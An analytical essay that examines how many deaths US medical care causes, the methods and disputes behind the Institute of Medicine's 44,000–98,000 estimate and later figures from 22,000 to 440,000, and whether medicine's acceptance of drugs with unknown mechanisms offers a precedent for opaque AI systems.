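# How much harm does medicine tolerate, and would the same be acceptable for AI?

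## What is iatrogenic harm, and what is meant to limit it?

Iatrogenic harm is injury or death caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. The word comes from *iatros*, Greek for physician. Examples include bleeding caused by a blood thinner, an infection that enters through a surgical wound, an overdose, and a bad reaction to a correctly used drug. Only some of this harm results from mistakes, and estimates of how dangerous medicine is depend heavily on which harms researchers count.

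Much of the vocabulary comes from *To Err is Human* (2000), a book by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The book is best known for its estimate that medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 Americans in hospitals each year, and its definitions have also been in use for a long time.

### Errors, injuries and where they overlap

The Institute defines an error as either failing to carry out a plan as intended or using a plan that was wrong for its aim. An adverse event is an injury that results from medical management rather than from the patient's underlying condition. Either can occur without the other. When reviewers attribute an adverse event to an error, the Institute calls it preventable. A preventable adverse event is also negligent if the care fell below the legal standard of what one could reasonably expect of an average physician qualified to treat that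 patient. In a large study of New York hospital records from 1984, reviewers attributed 58 percent of adverse events to error and 27.6 percent to negligence, so the count of negligent injuries was less than half the count of preventable ones.

In the Institute's own example, a patient with no history of drug allergy takes an antibiotic and has an allergic reaction. The treatment caused the injury, so this is an adverse event, but nobody did anything wrong. If the allergy had been on record and the prescriber had not checked the file, or could not get it, the same reaction would have been a preventable adverse event caused by an error.

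The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) cites a study of community pharmacies that found mistakes in 1.7 percent of prescriptions filled, which comes to about 50 million errors a year across the United States. The great majority of medication errors do no harm, because someone catches the mistake or because the patient takes the wrong dose without ill effect.

An adverse drug event is any injury due to a medicine, with or without an error. An adverse drug reaction is narrower. The World Health Organization defined it in 1975 as a harmful and unintended response at the doses normally used in people, which excludes overdoses and other mistakes. Safety researchers coined "adverse drug event" to include those mistakes. Researchers who study drug effects in whole populations use the two terms differently. For them, an "event" is anything untoward that happens while a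 patient is on a drug, and a "reaction" is an event that they judge the drug to have caused.

Small differences in these definitions can change how much harm is counted. In 2004 another Institute committee widened "adverse event" to include harm from failures to act. If a patient has a second heart attack after doctors failed to prescribe a suitable beta-blocker, the attack is an adverse event under the wider definition, but under an older one it might have been attributed to the disease. The threshold for counting also matters. The New York reviewers counted an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge, and found one in 3.7 percent of admissions. A study of 1,047 patients in intensive care and surgical units counted every situation in which staff made an inappropriate decision when a better one was available, and found at least one for 45.8 percent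 of patients. Those patients were probably sicker than the New York average, which must explain some of the gap, but the two studies also measured different things.

### The layers of protection

Tests, approvals, monitoring, licenses, inspections and the threat of lawsuits are meant to limit this harm. Together they can be called an assurance regime. In the United States, the regime developed piecemeal, and different bodies run different parts of it.

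New drugs face the most demanding check. The maker tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose physicians and statisticians review them. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, approval means that the reviewers have judged that the drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients. The agency long expected two well-designed trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as two of the agency's most senior officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. The second trial made it less likely that a drug would be approved because of a lucky result. If 10,000 inert substances each had a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective in a trial, about 250 would look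 effective in one trial, but only about 6 would do so in two. Prasad and Makary argue that biological knowledge of how a drug acts can now provide much of the assurance lost by dropping the second trial.

However, *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* points out that the FDA can approve a drug that proves safe and effective even if nobody knows its mechanism, the biological interaction through which it works. For example, the mechanism of metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, is still partly unclear.

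Medical devices face more scrutiny the riskier they are. A high-risk device, such as one that sustains life, needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes an easier route, usually available for devices of low or moderate risk, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review. Clearance by comparison is only as good as the older device, and the FDA has removed 1,758 devices from the list of permitted comparators since 1976, most of them since 2012.

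Post-market surveillance begins once a product is on sale. Trials are often too small to reveal a rare harm or too short to reveal a slow one, and the people who enroll in them may not resemble the people who later take the drug. The FDA therefore collects reports of suspected harm, which are mandatory for drug manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients. When it launched a single new system for these reports in March 2026, the FDA said it receives about 6 million a year across everything it regulates, including cosmetics and animal food. A cluster of reports can be a sign of a possible problem, but the reports cannot be used alone to calculate a rate of harm, because they do not show how many people used the product safely or were harmed and did not report it.

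State boards license doctors and nurses and can discipline them. When *To Err is Human* was published, a license mainly showed what its holder knew at the start of their career, and most professionals never had to demonstrate their competence to the state again. Enforcement was also inconsistent. In the late 1990s Louisiana's board took 0.85 serious disciplinary actions for every 1,000 physicians and Alaska's took 15.40, a gap unlikely to be explained by the quality of their doctors alone. Specialist boards offer further certification, and each hospital decides which procedures each surgeon may perform there.

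Hospitals must be accredited or meet equivalent federal conditions to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits 77 percent of hospitals, according to *Explaining the Absence of Surgical Procedure Regulation* (Darrow, 2017). In 2000 the Institute of Medicine complained that the public saw accreditation as a seal of approval, although accreditors had paid only limited attention to safety. The Joint Commission has set yearly safety goals since 2003.

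Two further safeguards apply after something goes wrong. Staff file incident reports, and since 1995 the Joint Commission has required hospitals to trace the root causes of the most serious events. Malpractice law lets an injured patient sue, but it covers only negligent harm, and only when the patient finds out about it and goes to court.

### What nobody approves in advance

The strictest of these checks apply to products. Much harm arises later, when clinicians choose a drug, write the order, measure the dose, operate, or watch the patient overnight. The FDA regulates manufacturers but has no such power over hospitals or clinicians. The Institute of Medicine reports that in 1999 the FDA's office for drug risks estimated it could respond to only about half of the factors behind adverse events. It could address confusing labels, for example, but not doctors' bad handwriting.

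Surgery is the clearest case. American surgeons perform roughly 64 million procedures a year, from tooth extractions to heart operations, and according to Darrow, no state or federal agency approves new procedures or directly regulates existing ones. Regulators check the anesthetic, the implant, the surgeon's license and the building, but surgeons usually learn the operation itself from other surgeons. Techniques can differ between regions without anyone knowing which gives better results. Darrow's explanations include that patients vary, surgical trials are hard to run and no industry exists to submit applications. He does not think they fully excuse the gap, since physicians who prescribe drugs are also licensed and can be sued, and the drugs still need approval.

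A death in Boston in 1994 shows how much can go wrong after a drug has passed its tests. Betsy Lehman, a 39-year-old health reporter for the *Boston Globe*, entered the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute for treatment in a trial of high-dose chemotherapy. The correct dose of cyclophosphamide was 1,000 milligrams per square meter of body surface on each of four days. A physician in training mistook the four-day total for the daily dose and ordered 4,000 milligrams per square meter each day. Nobody caught the mistake, and the pharmacy's computer had no check for maximum doses. Lehman died of the overdose. The hospital discovered the error ten weeks later, when her treatment data went into the trial's computer. Investigators found that the protocols stated some doses as daily amounts and others as totals, often within the same document.

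### Three kinds of residual harm

Whatever gets past all the safeguards is residual harm, and it would be a mistake to treat it as one quantity.

Some iatrogenic harm is accepted on purpose. The FDA says "All drugs have risks," and its reviewers will approve a drug for a deadly, otherwise untreatable disease despite dangers that would rule out a drug for a milder one. An allergic reaction in a patient with no history of allergy is one example of accepted harm, because the regulator and the doctor knew that a few patients would react badly and went ahead to help the rest.

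Other harm persists although people know it happens and often know how to reduce it. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, a study by the inspector general of the US health department, found that a quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2018. Reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the harm, according to a companion HHS OIG memo. Nobody weighed this preventable harm against a benefit and approved it.

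Finally, some harm is never noticed, or is noticed but not recognized as harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that about half of the cases found by the inspector general's staff were missing from the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that in 46 percent of the missed cases, hospital staff had not considered the event to be harm. Outside reviewers who study patient records also miss any harm that nobody wrote down.

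A harm can move from one of these kinds to another. The Institute expected that some drug reactions that could not yet be prevented would become preventable, for instance through genetic tests before prescribing. If a hospital still skipped such a test, the harm would then be neglected rather than accepted. But the distinction matters for any argument from what medicine "tolerates", because an accepted death at least involves a judgment that the benefit was worth the risk, while a death that nobody noticed is no evidence of how much risk anyone agreed to.

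### Why the comparison with AI comes up

Developers of modern AI systems often cannot explain why a system produces a particular output, and researchers disagree about how far safety requires such an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of efforts to work out what happens inside these systems, asks whether anyone would still need that understanding if safety could be guaranteed by other means, and reports no agreement on whether the need will fade. Medicine offers a limited precedent for doing without it. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies the moods of psychiatric patients. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts how the philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs to defend opaque AI tools in the clinic. The reasoning is that if trials and monitoring made such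 drugs safe enough, they could do the same for AI. However, *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* starts from the common claim that 7 percent of approved drugs have no known primary target in the body, and finds only 13 such drugs after a computer-aided search checked against the literature. Prasad and Makary also reserve the right to demand more trials when a treatment's mechanism is nebulous, so even the regulator places some value on understanding. Above all, the precedent is persuasive only to the extent that medicine is safe, which depends on how many people it kills.

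## Where does the figure of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year come from?

The Institute of Medicine's committee based the estimate in *To Err is Human* on two earlier studies of hospital records, without examining any deaths itself. It scaled up their results to the 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997. The 98,000 comes from a study in New York and the 44,000 from one in Utah and Colorado, so the range is two separate estimates rather than a margin of error around one.

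### Two studies of hospital records

The New York study grew out of a dispute about malpractice lawsuits. Claims had been rising, and nobody had good figures on how often medical care injured patients or how often negligence was to blame. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) set out to measure both in what became known as the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*. They drew a random sample of 31,429 records, covering 51 hospitals, from the 2.67 million patients who left New York's non-psychiatric, non-federal hospitals in 1984.

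Trained nurses and records analysts first checked each record against 18 criteria, any of which might be a sign that care had gone wrong. The criteria included death, cardiac arrest, an unplanned return to the operating room, an unusually long stay and letters suggesting a possible lawsuit. Of the 30,195 records they checked, 7,817 met at least one criterion. Two doctors then independently read nearly all of those. Each doctor judged whether medical care, rather than the disease, had injured the patient, and rated their confidence on a scale of up to 6. The researchers counted an adverse event only if the average score was 4 or more, which meant the doctors thought it more likely than not that care had caused the injury. A supervising physician settled disagreements.

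The reviewers scored negligence in a similar way. One patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The examination was justified and the staff performed it properly, so the reviewers recorded an adverse event without negligence. Another patient had rectal bleeding, and his physician did only a limited examination and reassured him. Twenty-two months later, the patient had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers judged that a proper work-up might have found the cancer while it was curable, so they recorded an adverse event with negligence.

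The study found 1,133 adverse events. Weighted to represent the whole state, adverse events occurred in 3.7 percent of admissions, and 13.6 percent of these events ended in death. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 13,451 New Yorkers had died "at least in part" because of an adverse event. Only 647 of the 1,133 injuries happened during the sampled hospital stay. The others happened during an earlier stay or in outpatient care and were discovered during the sampled stay, so some of the deaths "in hospitals" began with care given somewhere else.

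The finding that 58 percent of adverse events were due to error comes from a companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991). The reviewing doctors also had to say whether a "reasonably avoidable error" could have caused each injury. The researchers defined this as a mistake in performance or thought, and left the doctors to apply their own criteria.

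Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, used similar methods to see whether New York was typical, sampling 15,000 patients who left hospitals in Utah and Colorado in 1992. They found adverse events in 2.9 percent of admissions and judged 53 percent of the events preventable, both fairly close to New York. But only 6.6 percent of the events were fatal, about half of New York's share. The Institute suggested that medicine might have changed between 1984 and 1992, or that the states' patients and health systems differed, but did not settle the question. New York looks like the outlier, because de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, reviewed eight studies of this type and found that a median of 7.4 percent of adverse events were fatal.

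### Rebuilding the calculation

The Institute's notes cite the sources for each estimate but don't show the arithmetic. Multiplying the published rates reproduces the New York figure almost exactly, but not the other estimate.

| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions, 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7%, or 1,243,000 | 2.9%, or 974,000 |
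| Adverse events that were fatal | 13.6%, or 169,000 | 6.6%, or 64,000 |
| Share judged preventable | 58%, or 98,000 | 53%, or 34,000 |
| Institute of Medicine's figure | 98,000 | 44,000 |

The two estimates differ mainly because a larger share of adverse events were fatal in the New York study (13.6 percent) than in the Utah and Colorado study (6.6 percent). Using the lower percentage would reduce the New York estimate to about 48,000 deaths.

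The Institute did not publish a calculation that leads to 44,000. In *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, Sox and Woloshin (2000) reviewed the cited studies and related articles and reported that the method behind the lower figure was unknown. Sox agreed with the general thrust of the Institute's report, but he told Relias Media, for *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*, that an organization publishing such inflammatory numbers had an "absolute obligation" to document them.

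A plausible guess is that the committee used a higher preventability rate for deaths in Utah and Colorado than for adverse events in general. The multiplication above assumes that the two rates are the same. If reviewers had judged about 68 percent of the Utah and Colorado deaths preventable, the result would be 44,000. Fatal events probably do involve more mistakes. In Utah and Colorado, about one in 11 negligent adverse events led to death, compared with about one in 15 of all adverse events. *Preventing medical injury* (Leape, Lawthers and Brennan, 1993) reexamined the New York cases and classed two-thirds of all the adverse events as preventable, but 78 percent of the fatal ones. The committee did not use a separate rate for deaths in New York, though, since applying the 78 percent there would have given about 132,000 deaths, not 98,000.

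Lucian Leape, a surgeon, worked on the New York study and later sat on the Institute's committee. His memoir account, *When the IOM Speaks* (Leape, 2021), calls the 98,000 figure a "last minute extrapolation" by Janet Corrigan, the project's director. She was updating an estimate of more than 120,000, which Leape and Berwick (1999) had published from the same New York data only two months before the Institute's report came out. Leape attributes the drop to a fall in hospital admissions, but that can only be part of the explanation. Combining 1997's admissions with the two-thirds preventable share from 1993 still gives about 113,000, so the switch to a preventable share of 58 percent seems to have mattered more.

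Both figures also rest on few deaths. The Doctors Company objects in its *Institute of Medicine Report* that the national figure of 98,000 comes from about 180 deaths in the New York sample. The company insures doctors against malpractice claims and has an interest in a low number, but the objection is fair. Brennan and colleagues gave the fatal share as 13.6 percent, with a standard error of 1.7 points. That uncertainty alone gives the New York estimate a range of roughly 74,000 to 122,000. The range doesn't account for any mistakes in the doctors' judgments of the cases, or for any differences between New York in 1984 and the whole country in 1997.

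### Would the patients have died anyway?

In July 2000, Clement McDonald, Michael Weiner and Siu Hui of Indiana University attacked the figures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *IOM error report called exaggerated, inaccurate*, a trade-press article about the dispute, quotes McDonald describing the Institute's report as "hot and shrill". The three critics argued mainly that hospital patients who suffer adverse events are often very sick, and that many of them would have died even with perfect care. Measuring how many deaths the adverse events added would require comparing these patients with equally sick patients who had not been injured, and the New York study had no such comparison group.

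McDonald and his colleagues tried to build a comparison group from the published data. They took all the patients whose records had met the screening criteria, called them the high-severity group, and calculated that 1,069 of them had died. Across the roughly 7,700 records that the doctors reviewed, that is a death rate of about 14 percent, almost the same as the 13.6 percent among patients with adverse events. On this comparison, an adverse event hardly seems to raise the risk of death.

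In a reply printed in the same issue, *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, Leape pointed out that the screening criteria were signs that something had already gone wrong, not measures of how sick a patient had been on arrival. A patient who came through major surgery or a heart attack without complications might meet none of them, while some patients who did meet one were not very ill. Death was itself one of the criteria, so everyone in the sample who died was automatically in the comparison group. If the researchers had screened only for death, Leape noted, the comparison group's death rate would have been 100 percent.

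Leape is right about this, so the critics' calculation fails. But their underlying objection still holds, because he showed that their comparison group was bad without supplying a good one. Leape conceded that nobody can calculate the number of additional deaths from the study's data, and that hindsight bias, the tendency to blame an action once one knows that things ended badly, may have inflated the count.

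The New York researchers had warned about this nine years earlier. They described a comatose patient on a ventilator, with lung cancer that had spread, whose lung collapsed when staff inserted a catheter. The patient might otherwise have lived only a few more hours or days, but the reviewers still attributed the death to medical care. Nobody asked them to estimate how much life each patient had lost. Brennan and colleagues therefore cautioned that these deaths were not directly comparable, in economic terms, with deaths in car accidents, whose victims are generally younger and healthier. The Institute of Medicine nevertheless compared its estimate with the 43,458 Americans killed in motor vehicle accidents, and presented medical error as the cause of more deaths.

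Leape went back over the deaths that reviewers had blamed on negligence and sorted them into two groups. In 14 percent, as with the cancer patient, the patient was severely ill and the error tipped the balance. In the other 86 percent, the error was a major factor in the death. One of these patients had signs of a blocked intestine that went untreated for more than 24 hours, until it ruptured and caused an overwhelming infection. This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, against the idea that most of the deaths were small mishaps in people who were already dying. Leape was defending his own study with an unpublished classification, and an error can be a major factor in the death of a patient who would have died anyway. Leape also wrote that the study had excluded terminally ill patients, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the cancer patient.

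He also made the moral argument that a fatal mistake matters just as much when the patient was likely to die soon. That seems correct as a statement of what doctors owe their patients, but it doesn't show that 98,000 people would have gone home alive if nobody had made a mistake. At best, the figure is an estimate of how many deaths an avoidable error contributed to.

### Who decides what was preventable?

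Sox and Woloshin found good support for the claim that between 2.9 and 3.7 percent of admissions involve an adverse event. They found less support for the claim that about half of those events are preventable, and the least for the estimates of preventable deaths. They wrote that the original studies had not properly defined a preventable adverse event, and that nobody had formally tested whether doctors could judge preventability reliably.

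In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, Troyen Brennan, the New York study's lead author, went further and mistakenly wrote that reviewers in the two studies had never judged whether errors caused the injuries. Richardson, Bisgard and Berwick (2000), three members of the Institute's committee, replied by quoting the instruction to look for a reasonably avoidable error. The instruction came from the companion paper, on which Brennan was the second author. They added that the Utah and Colorado study had used similar methods.

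The reviewers did answer the question, but "a mistake in performance or thought" leaves a great deal to each doctor's judgment, so Sox and Woloshin's complaint about reliability stands. The New York team tested the reliability of related judgments, and the results are not reassuring. At two hospitals, a second team reviewed 318 records again. One review found 48 adverse events and the other found 56, with only 35 in common. For negligence, they found 13 and 16 cases, with only four in common. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement, is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.61 for adverse events, which Brennan and colleagues considered good, and 0.24 for negligence. Judging preventability means deciding whether someone made a mistake, so it is probably closer in difficulty to judging negligence.

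Brennan and colleagues found the similar totals somewhat reassuring. If different doctors pick different cases but reach about the same number, the overall rate may be sound even if many individual verdicts are wrong. That holds only if the doctors' mistakes cancel out. Two teams with the same hindsight bias would also agree on the total, and both totals would be too high. Thomas and colleagues later had doctors review 500 of the Utah and Colorado records to check the method's accuracy. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, they found that reviewers could be wrong almost a third of the time, depending on the rules they followed.

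### Reasons the figure may be too low

Leape has always argued that the real number is higher. The records are incomplete, since clinicians may hide a mistake or never realize they made one. Leape cites autopsy studies that found potentially fatal misdiagnoses in 20 to 40 percent of cases. The two studies also missed nearly everything that happened outside hospitals unless it led to an admission, and by 2000 more than half of surgical procedures were done outside hospitals. The Institute added that requiring two reviewers to agree was a strict standard.

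Researchers who look harder find more harm. In a study of 815 consecutive patients on the general medical wards of a university hospital, which the Institute cites, 36 percent had an illness caused by their care, and in 2 percent it was thought to have contributed to death. Leape also cites a study of patients who died of heart attacks, pneumonia or strokes, in which 14 to 27 percent of the deaths were preventable. He calls the study large, but it covered only 182 deaths. He calculates that infections of surgical wounds alone kill about 20,000 people a year, but that total includes infections that no one could have prevented, so it isn't directly comparable to a count of deaths from error.

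The argument from missing records is strong for injuries but weaker for deaths. Death was one of the 18 criteria in the first screening in New York, so the screening would almost never miss a patient who died in hospital, though it could easily miss one with a milder injury. Leape notes that the study also left out 6 percent of hospital-caused injuries, which were discovered only after the patient had gone home. Those patients had survived their stay, so leaving them out can have had little effect on the number of deaths in hospital. The doctors could not identify a death as caused by an error if its record gave no hint of one, and there is no way to tell from the records how many such deaths there were.

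Finding more adverse events does not necessarily mean finding more deaths, either. In the studies that de Vries and colleagues reviewed, the median rate of adverse events was 9.2 percent of admissions, about two and a half times New York's. But the events were less often fatal than in New York, and reviewers judged only 43.5 percent of the events preventable. Multiplying medians is crude, but applied to 33.6 million admissions, these rates give about 100,000 preventable deaths a year, almost the same as the Institute's upper figure.

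## Why do later estimates range from 22,000 to over 400,000?

Researchers have mostly counted deaths from medical error in two ways. Some follow the Institute of Medicine and scale up from adverse events found in a sample of hospital admissions. Others have doctors judge which patients' deaths better care would have prevented, then apply the preventable share to all hospital deaths. The best-known American estimates since 2010 based on admissions range from about 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year. Using the second method gives about 22,000.

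### From 38 deaths to 440,000

The figure of 440,000 comes from James (2013), *A New, Evidence-based Estimate of Patient Harms Associated with Hospital Care*. ProPublica describes James as a NASA toxicologist who runs an advocacy group and wrote a book about the death of his 19-year-old son after what he maintains was negligent hospital care. He based the estimate on four of the 20 recent studies he found and reviewed no patient records for it.

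All four studies mainly used the Global Trigger Tool, in which nurses or pharmacists scan a patient's record for clues that something went wrong, such as an order to stop a medicine, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A doctor then decides whether an adverse event happened and how serious it was. The most serious category is for events that contributed to the patient's death.

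| Patients | Records reviewed | Deaths to which an adverse event contributed | Share of events treated as preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients in two counties, 2008 | 278 | 3 | Not stated |
| Medicare patients nationwide, October 2008 | 838 | 12 | 44% |
| Three hospitals that take complex cases, October 2004 | 795 | 9 | 100% |
| Ten North Carolina hospitals, 2002–2007 | 2,341 | 14 | 63% |
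| Total or average | 4,252 | 38 | 69% |

The 38 deaths amount to 0.89 percent of the records. James multiplied this rate by the 34.4 million hospital discharges in 2007 and by the 69 percent, which gave 210,000 preventable deaths a year.

The 69 percent is the weakest part of that calculation. David Classen and colleagues, who studied the three hospitals with complex cases, did not try to judge preventability. They believed that all adverse events may ultimately be preventable, so James used 100 percent for their study in his average. If he had averaged only the two studies in which doctors judged preventability, the total would have been about 164,000.

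The national estimate also rests on only 38 deaths. Even with a random sample of the country's patients, chance alone would give a range of roughly 150,000 to 290,000. The sample wasn't random. Medicare patients tend to be sicker than the average patient, and the North Carolina hospitals, which supplied more than half of the records, probably pull the estimate down because that state had made unusual efforts to improve safety.

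James suggests that his estimate is higher than the Institute of Medicine's partly because trigger tools are better at finding adverse events. The New York study found adverse events in 3.7 percent of admissions, while the four studies James used found serious ones in 14 to 21 percent. But the difference in deaths is much smaller. Fatal adverse events, preventable or not, occurred in about 0.5 percent of admissions in New York, compared with 0.89 percent in James's estimate.

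James then more than doubled the 210,000. Trigger tools rarely pick up missed diagnoses or failures to act, and reviewers can't find mistakes that left no trace in the record. To correct for this, he used a study of 998 patients treated in Massachusetts hospitals. Their records showed 11 serious preventable adverse events, and interviews with the patients 6 to 12 months after discharge revealed 21 more. That would justify multiplying the estimate by about three, but James only doubled it and then added 20,000 deaths from missed diagnoses. The result is about 440,000, or one in six American deaths.

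The Massachusetts study cannot justify the doubling. Its patients had all lived long enough to be interviewed, so their answers show that records miss injuries such as wound infections and blood clots, but not how often records miss fatal mistakes. James acknowledges that nobody can estimate the total with statistical rigor.

ProPublica asked three prominent safety researchers about the estimate: Lucian Leape, Classen himself, and Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins. All three found it credible and said it was time to stop citing 98,000. The American Hospital Association preferred the older number because it came from a larger sample of records and because experts had not agreed that the trigger tool could support a national estimate. Both objections are reasonable, even though hospitals have an interest in a low figure.

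### The "third leading cause of death"

Three years later, Makary published his own estimate with Daniel in *Medical error* (2016). They calculated an average death rate from studies published since the Institute's report and applied it to all American hospital admissions in 2013. The result was 251,454 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third most common cause of death in the United States, after heart disease and cancer.

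Makary and Daniel used some of the same studies as James. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, they extrapolated Classen's nine deaths to 400,000 a year nationwide, and the 14 deaths in North Carolina to about 135,000. Neither study was meant to estimate a national total. Rheumatology Republic's *No, medical errors aren’t 3rd top cause of US deaths* adds that Classen's paper reported eight deaths potentially related to error, not nine, and that only nine of the 14 North Carolina deaths followed preventable harm. The North Carolina discrepancy matters less than it seems, because extrapolating from all 14 deaths and then multiplying by 63 percent, the share of events judged preventable, gives roughly 135,000.

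A much larger source, from the hospital-rating company HealthGrades, may have mattered more. The company had used software to search data from 37 million Medicare hospitalizations between 2000 and 2002 for 16 kinds of safety incident. It classed 263,864 deaths as potentially attributable to these incidents. Almost three-quarters of those deaths were in two categories, "failure to rescue" and unexpected deaths among patients admitted for low-risk conditions. An unexpected death may be a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of an error.

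Dividing 263,864 by 37 million gives 0.71 percent. At that rate, about 35 million admissions a year would result in roughly 250,000 deaths, almost the same as Makary and Daniel's result. The match could be a coincidence, but if they weighted the studies by size, HealthGrades would have far outweighed the others. Their estimate would then depend almost entirely on a computer search of older patients' data, with no doctor judging whether each death was preventable.

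Makary and Daniel thought their figure was too low because it counted only hospital deaths from errors that reviewers could find in records. They also accepted that the assumptions behind the extrapolation might limit its accuracy. They called for better data and proposed, among other things, adding a question to death certificates about whether a preventable complication of care had contributed to the death.

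Makary and Daniel's example shows how hard that question would be to answer. A young woman who had recovered from a transplant returned to hospital with vague symptoms, and doctors put a needle into the sac around her heart. The needle grazed her liver, and she later bled to death. Her death certificate gave a cardiovascular cause. Makary and Daniel present this as a death from error. Medical care clearly killed her, but that alone doesn't make her death preventable. Science-Based Medicine objects that such bleeding is a known complication even when experts do the procedure, and that Makary and Daniel's account doesn't establish whether the procedure was unnecessary or badly done.

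### Could a third of hospital deaths be errors?

About 715,000 Americans die in hospital each year. Science-Based Medicine points out that 251,000 deaths from error would be about 35 percent of all hospital deaths. James's 440,000 would be more than 60 percent, although his total includes people who die after going home. Both shares are logically possible, but either would mean that doctors who study hospital deaths miss an enormous number of mistakes.

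Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, criticized Makary and Daniel for combining rates from earlier studies without following the guidelines for pooling results or accounting for the uncertainty of the extrapolation. Those studies also could not clearly establish whether an adverse event had contributed to a patient's death. Like McDonald and his colleagues in 2000, Shojania and Dixon-Woods warned that many of these patients may have died of their disease, since the sickest patients receive the most treatment and so have the most adverse events.

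*Hospital deaths and adverse events in Brazil* offers a partial test of this argument. The odds of dying were about 11 times as high for patients who had a preventable adverse event as for others. After the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, the odds were still about eight times as high, so severity explains only some of the link. After the same adjustment, the odds were also about six times as high for patients whose adverse events could not have been prevented. This suggests that adverse events are partly a sign of a complicated case, which the adjustment may not fully capture.

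James objected to being grouped with Makary and Daniel, whose paper he had himself criticized. He said he had estimated how many people died prematurely because of mistakes in hospital, and had acknowledged that an illness such as cancer or heart disease was probably also a basic cause of their deaths. This clarification is fair, but it makes the number much less alarming than it sounds, because someone who dies a day early from an error counts the same as someone who loses forty years.

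Shojania and Dixon-Woods also worry that focusing on deaths diverts attention from harms, such as pressure ulcers, that rarely kill but matter a great deal to patients.

### Starting from the deaths

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer took the other approach in 2001, in a paper subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) summarizes their results. Between one and 14 doctors reviewed each of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. After adjustment, they rated 6.0 percent of the deaths as preventable. Their agreement was poor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.34. This means that roughly a third of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between the deaths, and the rest depended on who read the record.

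Disagreement like this can inflate the count, because when preventable deaths are rare, random mistakes add more deaths than they remove. Suppose that 20 deaths in 1,000 were preventable and that doctors misjudged 5 percent of both the preventable and the unpreventable deaths. They would miss one of the 20 preventable deaths but wrongly add 49 of the other 980, for a total of 68.

Hayward and Hofer also asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived, as did Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, a Canadian study of 480 deaths. When they counted only patients who reviewers thought would otherwise have lived for more than three months, they put the rate of preventable death between 0.5 and 1.0 percent.

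Rodwin and colleagues searched for every study in which doctors reviewed a series of adult hospital deaths. They found 16 and pooled the eight that sampled deaths consecutively or at random. The other eight covered only particular kinds of patients, often chosen to find more preventable deaths. The pooled studies covered 12,503 deaths, and reviewers judged 3.1 percent of them preventable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.2 to 4.1 percent.

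Applying that rate to American hospital deaths is simple:

- 3.1 percent of 715,000 is 22,165 preventable deaths a year.
- 1.0 percent of 715,000 is 7,150 preventable deaths a year among patients who would otherwise have lived for more than three months.

The 7,150 is an upper figure, since the lower rate of 0.5 percent would give about 3,600. It is also much less reliable than the 22,165 because it is based on very few deaths. One percent of the 480 Canadian deaths is about five people, and one percent of Hayward and Hofer's 111 is about one.

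None of the eight pooled studies was American. Three were from the United Kingdom, two from Norway and one each from Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada, and the Dutch study supplied almost half of the deaths. The preventable share of deaths ranged from 1.4 to 4.4 percent across the studies, a wider spread than chance would explain. The lowest figure came from a Norwegian study, which gave a possible explanation unrelated to safety: Norway has no separate system of inpatient hospices, so many people go to hospital to die, and their deaths lower the preventable share.

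American hospitals could well be worse than European ones. Two older American studies, including the one of 182 deaths that Leape cited, rated 22 and 27 percent of deaths as preventable. But both concentrated on particular diagnoses, and the one Leape cited also picked hospitals with unusual death rates. Hayward and Hofer's 6.0 percent, applied to all American hospital deaths, would mean about 43,000 preventable deaths a year. Even that figure, which is probably too high because they left out patients admitted for end-of-life care, is a fraction of Makary and Daniel's estimate.

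### What death reviews miss

A review of hospital deaths leaves out everyone who was fatally harmed in hospital but died at home or in a nursing home. Most of the pooled studies also excluded children, maternity patients and psychiatric patients. But six of the eight studies included errors made before the patient was admitted. In a British study that counted these errors separately, they accounted for a quarter of the preventable deaths, so the number due to hospital care itself may be lower than 22,165.

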